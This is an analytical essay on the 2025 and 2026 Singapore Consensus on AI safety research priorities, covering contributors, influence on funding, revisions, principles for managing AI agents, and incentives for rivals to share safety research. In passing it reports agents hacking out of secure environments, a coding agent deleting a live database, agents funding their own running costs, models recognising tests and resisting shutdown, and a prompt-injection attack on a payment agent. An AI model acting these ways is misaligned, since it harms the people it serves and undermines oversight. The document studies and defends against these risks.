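Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), the planning committee, limited the Consensus to technical research, which they called "necessary" but "not sufficient" for AI safety. Leaving out policy is awkward because it was a large part of why Singapore held the meeting. In her opening remarks in April 2025, Teo asked participants to discuss how to turn safety research into "real, effective policy".

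The best reason for the omission is that it made agreement possible. A researcher in Beijing and one in San Francisco can both accept that nobody knows how to make an open-weight model resist tampering, even if they disagree about whether a government should ban its release. Good policy also depends on answers to technical questions. Teo warned in February 2026 that badly targeted rules could give citizens "a false promise" of protection, and asked whether watermarks or other labels were even the right response to harmful images. A law requiring watermarks would disappoint people if they were easy to remove, and research can establish whether they are.

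This defence is weaker where useful methods already exist but companies don't use them. When Singapore AISI published the second edition, it said that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. The edition describes the science on AI-generated sexual abuse material as comparatively mature. Safeguards that people cannot easily remove are still a research problem, but much of the remaining work is getting companies to adopt common standards, and a longer list of research topics would do little to help with that.

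In 2025, without waiting for the research, Singapore passed a law that requires online services to remove harmful content once someone notifies them. The law applies to the services that spread the images, so it does not require anyone to work out how to stop a model from making them. Teo did not attribute the law to the Consensus.

Tegmark had hoped for much more. He told Davies that before the next summit, in India, governments might start to treat AI like biotechnology, with national safety standards and required trials before release. In February 2026 Singapore, one of the governments most sympathetic to the idea, was still working out which requirements should be mandatory. Teo compared AI to an IKEA couch. The shop has the couch jumped on perhaps 25,000 times, a test that buyers rely on and could not reasonably run themselves. She said there was "no easy landing point just yet" for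 AI between legal requirements and industry schemes such as insurance.

She also worried that ministers could find discussions of AI safety "too theoretical" and lose interest. She advised starting with harmful images and cybersecurity, which ministers were already dealing with. The 2026 edition partly does this. It still describes itself as "not a policy document", but it groups its research priorities under headings such as cyber misuse and child safety, so officials no longer need to understand terms like "metrology" to find the relevant work.

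### Who acted on it

The Consensus has no budget and no owner, which was hard to avoid because its contributors could not commit their employers. It also gives no way to tell whether the field is making progress. That was easier to fix, because delegates at the 2023 conference had listed some signs of progress for each of their 12 questions, and the Consensus could have included similar signs for each entry.

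In late May 2025, the Singapore government announced that the Consensus would be "the foundation" for a ministerial roundtable on digital trust, according to TechNode Global. The roundtable's participants only acknowledged it. On the day of the announcement, Singapore's AI safety institute also signed a statement of cooperation with its French counterpart, but the published account does not connect the two.

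A follow-up workshop treated the text more seriously as a subject for debate. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, with support from IMDA, invited people in Singapore to discuss "what's working, what's missing". Their event page, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, shows 38 people going. All three organisations had staff among the Consensus's contributors, so this was again mostly the same circle. The workshop may have helped with the second edition, though the event page does not mention one.

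Singapore's own research funding is a better test of the Consensus's influence, because the government sponsored the document and had good reason to use it. Three pieces of evidence suggest that the main funding decisions were based on other sources.

A grant call on AI governance research offered up to S$1.2 million per project over three years. AI Singapore's *AI RESEARCH-GOVERNANCE* dates the announcement to 15 April 2025, 11 days before the meeting, so the Consensus did not prompt it. Applications stayed open until 22 July, however, and applicants or assessors could have consulted the finished Consensus. The scheme also set aside up to S$300,000 of each joint project's funding for experts in the social sciences and humanities, covering the subject more broadly than the Consensus does.

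Another is the much larger plan the government announced in January 2026. The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) reports funding of more than S$1 billion through 2030, with responsible AI and resource-efficient AI among the priorities. Both priorities are older than the Consensus. Civil Service College's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* traces them to a National Research Foundation report from 2021–2022.

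The *About Us* page of Singapore's AI safety institute describes tests with South Korea of whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks, and tests with Canada of whether AI judges give consistent verdicts in different languages. The institute also studies emotional dependence on AI. This work fits the Consensus, but the Consensus lists such broad priorities that almost any AI safety work would fit, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The page mentions the Singapore meetings as events the institute contributes to, but does not cite the Consensus as a reason for its choice of work.

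O'Brien and colleagues use the Consensus as background. They note that it does not rank its priorities and, in a footnote, recommend it to readers who want more material on research and funding priorities. They had finished collecting their data before the Consensus existed, so it cannot have changed their design or results.

The clearest decision to follow from the Consensus was to hold another meeting. Teo said in February 2026 that Singapore hoped to update the priorities and that systems of several agents would "come up quite prominently". IMDA attributed the update to the growth of AI agents and of misuse, and the second exchange took place from 17 to 19 May. Revising the agenda after a year makes it more useful than abandoning it would, but the organisers were acting on their own document.

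The only hint of funding came when Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, welcomed "offers of funding" for global research projects prioritised through the Consensus. She did not name a funder, a project or an amount. In April 2025 she had told participants they would move "from questions to action" that day. Thirteen months later she hoped the funded projects would move them "from dialogue to action".

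## The 2026 edition: what was added, moved and dropped

The second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety took place on Sentosa island in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, though IMDA also counts 17 May. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended, two more countries than in 2025. The organisers again circulated a draft, took written and in-person comments, and revised the text several times. The final version came out in July, about two months after the meeting, compared with 12 days in 2025.

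Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a main report of about 40 pages and a companion report of about 30 pages on managing the risks of AI agents. The passage on safety cases still refers readers to section 1.6, which does not exist in the new edition.

### Who took part

The 2026 edition names about 120 people, including its secretariat. The table sorts them by employer, as before.

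| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People named | 113 | About 120 |
| Institutions in mainland China | 15 | About 22 |
| Large Chinese technology companies | None | 4 (Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei) |
| Large American AI companies | 11 | 6 |
| Government AI safety institutes | 9 | 4 |
| Committee | 8 academics | 14 people, including an IMDA official and the head of an industry body |

The four Chinese companies partly fill the largest gap in the 2025 list, but each has only one person on the new list, and DeepSeek, Baidu and Tencent still have none. The American presence shrank. Anthropic has two people, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have one each. Dan Hendrycks, the only person listed from xAI in 2025, is now listed under the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

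Governments outside the safety institutes were better represented. India's IT ministry and the UN Development Programme each had a contributor, and two people came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. The contributor list still includes no US federal agency, and it no longer includes anyone from METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research or Transluce, which all had people on the 2025 list. Their absence is unfortunate because testing AI systems became a larger part of the agenda, and the text uses Apollo's difficulties with Claude Opus 4.6 as a leading example.

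Only about 35 of the 120 contributors were also on the 2025 list. The core group changed much less, since 12 of the 14 committee members and five of the seven writing coordinators were on that list. The new contributors are some evidence that the agenda appeals beyond the first group, though they were commenting on a text prepared mostly by people from the 2025 list. Two of the coordinators, including one of the three lead writers, worked for Concordia AI in Beijing, whereas no coordinator in 2025 worked for a Chinese institution.

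### The evidence for a revision

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues argue that AI use and misuse have both grown faster than safety research. They report that revenue from frontier models rose by more than 400% in a year. Their evidence of harm varies in quality.

The largest number is an estimate, cited by Bengio and colleagues, that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. The percentage doesn't show how many videos there were, since a rise from 10 to about 2,610 would produce it. A UNICEF figure is more informative. In 11 countries, 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

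Bengio and colleagues report that new models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. This is strong evidence of what the models can do but weaker evidence of harm, because software becomes safer when a defender finds and fixes a flaw. The outcome depends on who finds the flaws first and how quickly users install the patches, so they call for research on distributing patches faster, as well as for harder tests of hacking ability.

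The biological evidence is less direct. Several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk of misuse, and models beat PhD-level experts on some benchmarks. The 2026 edition concludes that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years". That range is too wide to help much with planning. The laboratory trial of novices it cites was mildly reassuring about mid-2025 models.

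Open-weight models connect these risks. By common benchmarks, they were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. Suppose a developer releases a closed model in January and adds safeguards because it is good at hacking. A similar model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards might appear between April and the following January. Hospitals and banks would have until then to prepare, but would not know in advance how long that was.

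Events since the meeting have supported the 2026 edition's concern about agents inside AI companies. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Two METR findings from the autumn add to the concern about measurement. Its October review found the risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models to be low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and in November it reported that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research were getting harder to measure. Google's October account of a training run also supported the edition's warning that training a model against its monitor can make the monitor less reliable.

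### What moved and what disappeared

The page counts give a rough idea of how the balance changed.

| Area | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 10 | Three topics merged into one on evaluations, with more on worst cases and models that recognise tests |
| Development | 11 | 14 | New sections on open-weight models, agents and interaction between agents |
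| Control | 7 | 4 | Much of the monitoring moved to resilience |
| Societal resilience | One paragraph, within control | 6 | Now a separate area |

Five subjects lost their own headings in the main report. Parts of each survive elsewhere.

| 2025 heading | Where the subject went | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Metrology | Advice on better, more reproducible benchmarks | The three kinds of validity, the limits of insurance methods, and the link between precision and safety margins |
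| Model editing | Passing mentions; "unlearning" covers the removal of whole capabilities | Precise corrections to faults such as sycophancy |
| Off-switches | The companion report's principle of interruptibility | How to hand over a critical job, such as driving, after a shutdown |
| Containment | Sandboxing in the main report, and isolation in the companion report | Protecting models from theft |
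| Corrigibility | Tests of whether models resist shutdown | How to remove the incentive to resist, and whether self-modifying systems keep their goals |

The companion report covers off-switches in much more detail than *The Singapore Consensus* did, but corrigibility lost the most in the move. The companion report recommends putting the switch where the agent cannot reach it, instead of asking how to design an agent that has no reason to resist being switched off. That is more practical for today's agents, but it depends on the agent never finding a way to reach the switch, so the design question becomes more important as agents get better at hacking.

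The 2026 edition lists its additions but not its removals. The main report no longer covers unwanted distillation, models with deliberately planted faults, modular design or Ashby's law. Distillation is also the subject of a commercial dispute, which fits awkwardly in a text about shared interests, though the report does not give this as a reason for dropping it. The removal of planted faults is harder to understand, because they are one of the few ways to measure how often a safety test misses something.

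A less obvious change is in the entry on limiting autonomy, which proposed training systems without agency in 2025 and in 2026 covers sandboxing, or restricting what an agent can affect. The 2026 edition still recommends non-agentic systems as guardrails for agents, but it largely accepts that companies will build agents and focuses on limiting the damage. This is realistic, given how widely companies were already using agents.

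The 2025 text also quoted the *International AI Safety Report* on how much experts disagreed about the likelihood of losing control of AI. Bengio and colleagues replaced that passage with a description of "credible fears in the scientific community" that some systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace", citing agents that earned cryptocurrency to pay for their own running costs. The new evidence justifies more concern, but it doesn't show that the experts now agree, and someone who read only the 2026 edition wouldn't learn how divided they had been.

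### Resilience becomes a fourth area

Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a separate area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Much of the new chapter is existing material moved from control: user monitoring, watermarks, tools for tracing models and the tracking of AI chips. These help society see what is happening, which it has to do before it can respond.

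The section on incident response adds more to the 2025 edition, which gave the subject a single paragraph. It recommends both preventing incidents and preparing to limit their harm. For a biological attack, that could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, to make it harder for an attacker to get materials, and preparing to detect and contain an outbreak. For a cyberattack, it could mean using AI to find and repair flaws, and ensuring that essential services can recover. The section also covers shared incident reporting and teaching people to recognise AI scams.

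In this section, the Singapore Consensus treats smaller, earlier incidents as a chance to learn, because societies get better at handling disruption through practice and catastrophes are too harmful to practise on. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It argues that managing the threats that followed the model's arrival would prepare people for later generations of models. This works only if the later threats resemble the earlier ones, since practice at patching software would do little to prepare people for an epidemic.

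The chapter still has no measure of resilience. A government could pay for better backups, public education and an incident database and still not know which of them had reduced the likely harm. Hospitals or power companies could start by measuring how long they take to recover in realistic exercises, without waiting for new AI research.

### Open models, agents and internal use

The 2026 edition adds a section on open-weight models. Such models spread power more widely and are easier for safety researchers to study, but nobody can recall them after release. Bengio and colleagues take no general position on releasing them. They write that some models might enable serious misuse if open, others might concentrate too much power or hinder science if closed, and others might pose major risks either way.

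The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports modest progress on **machine unlearning**, which trains a finished model to lose a dangerous capability. The best tamper-resistant versions survived several hundred steps of hostile retraining, compared with the "dozens" reported for safeguards in 2025. Filtering the training data still works much better against biological knowledge, though nobody knows how many other kinds of capability it works for. The Consensus also recommends that developers retrain their own models for harmful purposes before release, to see what a criminal could achieve. Few developers do this, so a model that refuses every dangerous request may pass its safety tests even though a few hours of retraining would remove its safeguards.

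Testing the underlying model is not enough for an agent, because the agent's tools, instructions and surroundings also matter. The 2026 edition cites research in which models were often more likely to comply with harmful requests as agents than as chatbots. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database (the 2026 edition calls it a codebase), which a chatbot with no access to the database could not have done.

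Interaction between agents is even harder to test. Suppose two airlines use AI agents to set fares, and each agent learns that profits rise when it matches the other's fare increases. Nobody told them to collude, and testing either agent alone would reveal nothing wrong. Researchers have made progress on such problems with simpler systems, but Bengio and colleagues report that nobody has yet applied those techniques to frontier models. Current agents based on language models are not trained to deal strategically with competing agents.

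The 2026 edition also adds developers' internal use of AI as a topic. Companies usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them, with no outside oversight. By 2026 they were using these models to develop new ones and to automate safety checks, which makes it harder for a company to understand how its own oversight works. The edition proposes basic measurements, including how research work is divided between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert instructions or safeguards, and whether automated safety research is keeping pace with automated capability research.

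The last of these could be particularly useful. If AI doubled the speed of both kinds of research, the balance between them would stay the same, but the time available for solving each safety problem would halve. If capability research sped up fourfold and safety research only twofold, the gap between them would widen as well. A company that reported only how productive its safety team had become would reveal neither problem. The Singapore Consensus also suggests secure systems for telling outside authorities about internal uses that cross a regulatory threshold, which legislators would still have to set.

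### A guide by policy area

A new guide at the front sorts the research into seven areas that officials already deal with:

- Cyber misuse
- Biological and chemical security
- Child safety and image-based abuse
- Mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- Open-weight models
- Loss of control and the automation of AI development

Each entry explains what is at stake, then lists the research that experts consider most urgent, with references to the main report. The mental health entry is about detecting and preventing growing harm to users, especially vulnerable ones, before and after a product's release, and it lists five kinds of research.

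| Priority in the guide | Research task |
|---|---|
| Prevent and measure sycophancy | Write specifications that reward what helps users, and check that they do |
| Screen broadly before release | Look quickly for harms that nobody has predicted |
| Run real-world trials | Measure effects on users while expanding access gradually |
| Monitor for vulnerable users | Find them with few false alarms |
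| Escalate concerns and report incidents | Design procedures that get a warning to someone who can act on it |

As an example of the third row, a health ministry worried about chatbots and depression could fund a trial modeled on drug testing. Researchers would offer the chatbot to a few hundred volunteers, compare them with a similar group who did not get it, and expand the trial only if the results were acceptable. Without the comparison group, a high rate of depression among users would not show that the chatbot had caused it, since people may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely.

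The guide is much easier to use than the 2025 list, and it begins to set priorities by highlighting a few tasks in each area. It does not compare the areas, however, so it doesn't help a ministry that can fund only one decide which to choose. Some cross-references also point to sections that lack the relevant material. For example, the entry on agents refers readers to section 3.1 for intervening while an agent is running, but the entries there cover hardware, monitoring and written reasoning, with nothing specific about stopping an agent.

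### Ten principles for managing agents

The companion report is more a guide to current practice than a list of unsolved problems. It describes what companies already do and compares it with laws and guidance in the US, China, Singapore and the EU. It also sets out ten principles and suggests tasks for the developers of agents, the organisations that use them and the cloud companies that host them.

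| Stage | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege | The agent has only the access its current task needs |
| Design | Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, and for whom |
| Design | Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what it did |
| Testing | Validated deployment | Release depends on tests suited to its autonomy and the stakes |
| Testing | Adversarial resilience | It can withstand, detect and recover from attacks |
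| Testing | Multi-agent stability | Failures don't spread or build up between agents |
| Operation | Runtime assurance | It still behaves as it did when approved |
| Operation | Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions |
| Operation | Legibility | People can understand why it acted |
| Operation | Human oversight | People make the decisions that most need their judgement |

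Suppose a bakery uses an agent to read its email and pay its suppliers. A fraudster posing as the flour supplier sends an email with hidden instructions to pay $4,800 into a new account, and the agent follows them. This kind of attack is called **prompt injection**.

Under least privilege, the agent receives permission for each bill to pay one registered supplier, up to the amount due, and the permission then expires. The bank's software rejects the new account, however convincing the email was, and the agent has no permission to add suppliers. Bengio and colleagues stress that access should change with the task, because an agent that collects permissions over time ends up with far more than it needs.

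With traceable identity, the agent contacts the bank using its own credentials instead of logging in as the bakery's owner. It also presents proof that the owner authorised it and within what limits. The bank can then apply stricter rules to the agent than to the owner, and the owner can cancel the agent's access without being locked out of the account. The credentials need an expiry date, or the agent might keep making payments under the authority of a manager who has left.

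Interruptibility matters if a fraudulent payment gets through. The owner needs a stop control in the payment system, where the agent cannot alter it. IBM has proposed a "containment ladder" with several steps between doing nothing and shutting everything down. The owner might first slow the payments, then cut off the agent's access to the bank account while it continues to sort email, and finally stop the agent altogether. Reversing payments also takes planning. If the payment system holds each transfer for an hour, the owner can cancel it within that hour, but afterward the bakery has to ask for its money back.

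Human oversight covers payments that the rules allow but a person should see. Singapore's framework for agents suggests asking for approval when an action is high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, or when it crosses a boundary the user has set. If the bakery pays 200 bills a month, the owner might have to approve only the 12 that exceed $2,000 or look very different from the supplier's usual bill. Asking about all 200 would probably make the check worse because of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic and Perplexity have both warned of this. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted their agents more often, so they were still watching to some extent.

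The companion report recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes but riskier for fraud, because six months of correct payments to honest suppliers are little evidence of how the agent will treat a dishonest one. The safeguards can also share a weakness. If the fraudster changes the flour supplier's details in the bakery's own records, the payment limit will allow the transfer and the approval screen will show a familiar name.

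Some principles are more mature than others. Bengio and colleagues find the strongest agreement at the design stage, especially on least privilege, and fewer established practices for testing. They identify multi-agent systems and agents' supply chains (the outside tools and software agents rely on) as areas of ongoing research. Multi-agent stability is therefore the least settled principle, and the supply-chain part of adversarial resilience is also immature. Commercial secrecy makes multi-agent stability harder to study, because two companies may be unwilling to let anyone test how their agents interact. Legibility is mixed, because governments widely require explanations but a model's written reasoning may not be the real reason for what it did.

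The companion report describes its findings as exploratory and treats independent adoption of the same practice by several organisations as a sign of convergence. But companies can adopt the same practice because it is cheap or because a regulator expects it. Much of the evidence comes from developers' own descriptions of their products, and the report has few measurements of how much harm each practice prevents. It also relies a good deal on the host's own policy, citing Singapore's framework for agents under six of the ten principles. According to MLex (2026), Singapore published version 1.5 of that framework by 20 May, just after the meeting, with feedback from more than 60 companies and new guidance on agent identity and on people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

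### What the writers concede

In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to rank them. The text contains no vote or survey showing where contributors differed. Bengio and colleagues also note that they drafted it in English, that contributors came from only some parts of the world, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI.

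The 2026 edition concedes that known methods could have prevented some of the incidents that motivated it. The executive summary says this of "many" recent incidents, but the chapter on development and the conclusion say it only of "some". The clearest case is AI that makes nude images of real people. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse such requests, but some commercial providers lacked effective safeguards, although the techniques existed. In response, the 2026 edition proposes research into why companies leave out safeguards they already have.

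The Singapore Consensus goes further and declines to claim that a lack of science is the main bottleneck to managing AI risk. It describes technical solutions as "far from sufficient" without robust policies. This is most true where good methods already exist, such as those for refusing requests for nude images. Research is still essential for open-weight models, because companies cannot obey a rule to prevent tampering that nobody yet knows how to stop.

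The 2026 edition also calls on policymakers to help make some of the science possible, whereas the 2025 edition mostly offered science to them. Researchers need evidence that only developers hold, so governments could help by requiring more transparency and better incident reports.

### Reactions

Independent published reactions to the 2026 edition are hard to find, and most comment has come from the organisers. On its page for the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, the Singapore AISI calls the edition an "updated global understanding" of top-priority research problems. The writers' own account of their disagreements does not support so strong a claim.

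Teo spoke at the May meeting, before the text was final. She said the work begun a year earlier had unexpectedly proven very timely. She also announced a programme to accredit independent AI testers so that companies would know whom to trust. This fits the edition's support for outside testing. She described four concerns for Singapore: fakes and scams, cyberattacks, jobs, and dependence on AI from a few companies and countries. The edition covers cyberattacks at length and some kinds of fakes, but it has no research area for jobs or for a small country's dependence on systems it cannot inspect.

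## Whether rivals have shared safety research, up to December 2026

By December 2026, rival AI developers had openly published a good deal of safety research, and scientists from rival countries had written research agendas together. There was much less public evidence that American and Chinese institutions had run safety experiments together or exchanged unpublished findings. The Consensus argues that some sharing serves each rival's own interest, which is a reason to expect more of it.

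The argument for sharing safety research has two premises. The first is that misuse or a malfunction in one country can do harm in another. Bengio and colleagues add that a few well-publicised incidents can set back a technology everywhere, as they say happened with nuclear energy and space shuttles. The second is that some safety knowledge gives its owner little competitive edge. If both are true, a developer loses little by sharing that knowledge and gains when its rivals have fewer accidents.

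In 2025, Song and colleagues defined areas of mutual interest as research and information that developers would find it in their self-interest to share widely. The 2026 definition is weaker because it covers anything developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating on". A company that doesn't need to keep something secret may still have no reason to spend its engineers' time sharing it.

The two editions label different areas, and both state that their examples are incomplete.

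| Area | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Some | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-management standards and frameworks | Yes | Yes |
| Verification | "Certain" mechanisms | Also hardware that attests what a chip is running |
| Filters for training data | Not labelled | Yes |
| Managing open-weight models | Not labelled | Yes |
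| Protocols for AI agents | Not labelled | Yes |

The reasons for the additions differ. Filters are easy to share, and no developer benefits from having sexual abuse material or bioweapon protocols in its training data. Open-weight models cross borders, and no single developer can control them. Companies probably have the strongest commercial reason to share agent protocols, because a website can't easily check an agent's identity if every company uses its own format.

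The 2025 edition also warned that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share, although a country might gain by telling others that a new model could help criminals. The 2026 entry on dangerous capabilities leaves out this warning.

### Which research is risky to share

Both editions of the Consensus rely on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the same month as the first Singapore meeting. Five of its 22 authors contributed to the 2025 Consensus. None listed a Chinese institution, so the paper's analysis of what rivals could safely share reflects only some of the rivals' perspectives.

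Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks:

- **Advancing AI everywhere.** Some safety methods also make models perform better. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- **Helping a rival catch up.** Evaluators use special techniques to find the most a model can do. One of these, telling a model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products.
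- **Exposing other secrets.** Researchers who study how AI could attack a country's computer networks may need to know where those networks are weak.
- **Giving a partner the chance to do harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software, or use shared computers for something dangerous.

They then rate four kinds of work against these risks.

| Kind of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
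|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols rank as the safest area for cooperation because the people writing them mostly record what everyone already knows, so working on them together also produces the least new research. It also has political risks because companies and states often use standards bodies to promote their own interests, although Bucknall and colleagues think the most influential bodies still work well.

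Verification suits cooperation between rivals because they can decide in advance which claims to check. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector counting the chips in a data centre might also learn about its security systems, and a partner who helped design the verification method could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

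They consider evaluations and infrastructure harder, but do not advise rivals to avoid them. The risk depends largely on the subject. A joint test of whether models give biased answers reveals little about national security, while a joint test of hacking ability could reveal a lot, especially if a rival got access to the model. Research on how to make tests reliable also looks fairly safe.

The Consensus slightly overstates what this analysis supports. Both editions cite it when they name "risk evaluations" among the particular areas for cooperation, although evaluations are one of the analysis's two harder categories. The analysis supports cooperation on tests of bias or research on reliability, but its support is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities, which both editions single out.

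The ratings are also the authors' judgements, not measurements. The analysis leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so a project could be rated minimal on all four risks and still achieve nothing. Predicting whether rivals will share research also requires considering what they would gain from it.

### When sharing pays

Suppose two rival developers, A and B, have each fixed a different safety problem. Using invented numbers, each developer gains 4 points from receiving the other's fix, because it helps prevent its own accidents. A developer that gives its fix away gains 3 points, because an accident at its rival would hurt it too, but loses 1 point for the staff time, leaving a net gain of 2. The table shows A's score first.

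| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 6, 6 | 2, 4 |
| A withholds | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A scores 2 points more by sharing, and the same is true for B, so neither has to trust the other. This is the situation the Consensus refers to.

If each fix also improves the recipient's model, it moves 4 points of commercial or military advantage from the giver to the recipient. The giver then nets 3 − 1 − 4 = −2 points, and the recipient gains 4 + 4 = 8.

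| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| A withholds | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each developer now scores 2 points more by withholding, whatever the other does. If both withhold, each scores 0 instead of the 6 they would get if both shared. Withholding becomes the better choice when the spillover exceeds 2 points, the net gain from sharing in the first table.

A spillover can also make sharing worse for both developers. Suppose each shared fix also speeds up AI development everywhere, and the added danger lowers each developer's score by another 4 points per fix. If both share, each scores 6 − 8 = −2, which is worse than if both had kept their fixes to themselves.

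The second and third cases match the first two risks on Bucknall and colleagues' list, in reverse order, and they need different responses. When the problem is a rival catching up, the developers could agree to swap fixes. Each would have to check that the other had shared what it knew, which is difficult because outsiders cannot see findings that a company keeps secret. Hardware that counts chips would not help with that check. When the problem is faster AI progress everywhere, swapping fixes makes it worse, and the developers should look for other research to share.

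The spillover is more than a theoretical worry, since it was Anthropic's reason for redacting much of the evidence in METR's October study.

The 3 points that a giver gains from its rival's safety are also questionable. Song and colleagues write that no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur. This is convincing for an engineered pandemic, but less so for a chatbot that embarrasses its maker, because some customers may move to a competitor. If B's trouble would bring A 1 point of new business, A would lose that point as well as the staff time by giving B the fix, so A has a reason to keep quiet even without any spillover.

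### How far the aviation comparison goes

The comparison with Boeing and Airbus is strongest on reputation. A crash can make passengers nervous about flying in general, and an AI disaster could similarly hurt uninvolved developers. The comparison also holds for faults that different products share. Attacks that work on one AI model often work on others, so a warning from one developer could protect the customers of several.

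The same fact makes AI reports more dangerous to circulate than reports of engine failures, which rarely help anyone cause another. A report of a successful attack on a model may show readers how to repeat it. Developers could withhold the details until others had fixed the flaw, but nobody can recall an open-weight model to fix it.

AI accidents are also easier to miss or hide than airliner crashes. Anthropic at first overlooked one of its own cybersecurity incidents, and a company that wanted to conceal such an incident could often do so.

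Much of the system for sharing aircraft accident data is compulsory, though Song and colleagues describe manufacturers as sharing it voluntarily. The Chicago Convention's rules require the country where an airliner crashes to open an investigation, and allow the country that manufactured it to take part. AI has no worldwide equivalent. The governments behind Boeing and Airbus are also mostly allies, which makes it easier for the two companies to cooperate than for American and Chinese AI developers.

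Bucknall and colleagues describe a closer precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. In the terms of the payoff table, the gain from a rival's safety was very large because a Soviet accident could have led to war. The spillover was very small because early versions of the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

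Few AI safety methods can be separated so neatly from the systems they protect. A filter for training data, or an off-switch that runs on separate infrastructure, comes fairly close. A new training method that makes a model more honest probably does not, because it might also make the model better at other things.

### What scientists and companies had shared

Academics were cooperating before the Consensus. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and stayed ahead through 2022, when the data end. Even so, a large majority of the American work had no foreign co-author.

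Chinese and Western scientists also meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series that has issued several consensus statements. In Venice, some months before the Singapore meeting, participants identified verification as a possible area for cooperation.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge a shared view or pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. In 2024, leading developers made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and 17 companies signed a separate set in China. Both are coordination by this definition. Making similar commitments may help companies work together later, but it doesn't require them to share any findings.

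Writing an agenda jointly takes some collaboration, but the research that follows may still happen separately. The 2026 Singapore exchange went a little further. Staff of both American and Chinese companies contributed, and the companion report drew on developers' accounts of how they manage AI agents. Competitors were therefore exchanging information about safety, but they mainly recorded current practice, which falls in the category that Bucknall and colleagues rated safest.

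Companies shared more by publishing on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act against its intentions and released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Anthropic also published detailed accounts of its incidents, and a competitor in Beijing could read both companies' publications without negotiating for access.

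The first payoff table predicts this for information with little spillover, which a company may publish regardless of what its rivals do. The drawback is that each company decides what to leave out.

### Joint testing, mostly among friends

Governments have collaborated most directly on testing. The American and British safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot exercise using testing software that its British and Singaporean members had developed. Singapore later ran joint tests with South Korea and Canada.

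Governments made the most progress in one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder, probably because they chose friendly partners. Britain would gain little military advantage over the United States from seeing how an American model performs, and the Americans would probably mind less if Britain gained one than if a rival did. China was not among the network's founding members. These exercises show that institutes in different countries can agree on a test and run it, but they are poor evidence that rivals would give each other access to their best models.

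An intermediary might help rivals share safety research. METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 let four competitors contribute to a shared result without opening their records to one another. But all four are American. A Chinese company might not trust an American non-profit with its secrets, and its government might not allow it to share them.

### The United States and China

Official talks between the American and Chinese governments started later than academic cooperation and have moved more slowly. The two countries' presidents first discussed AI when they met in 2023. Officials held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

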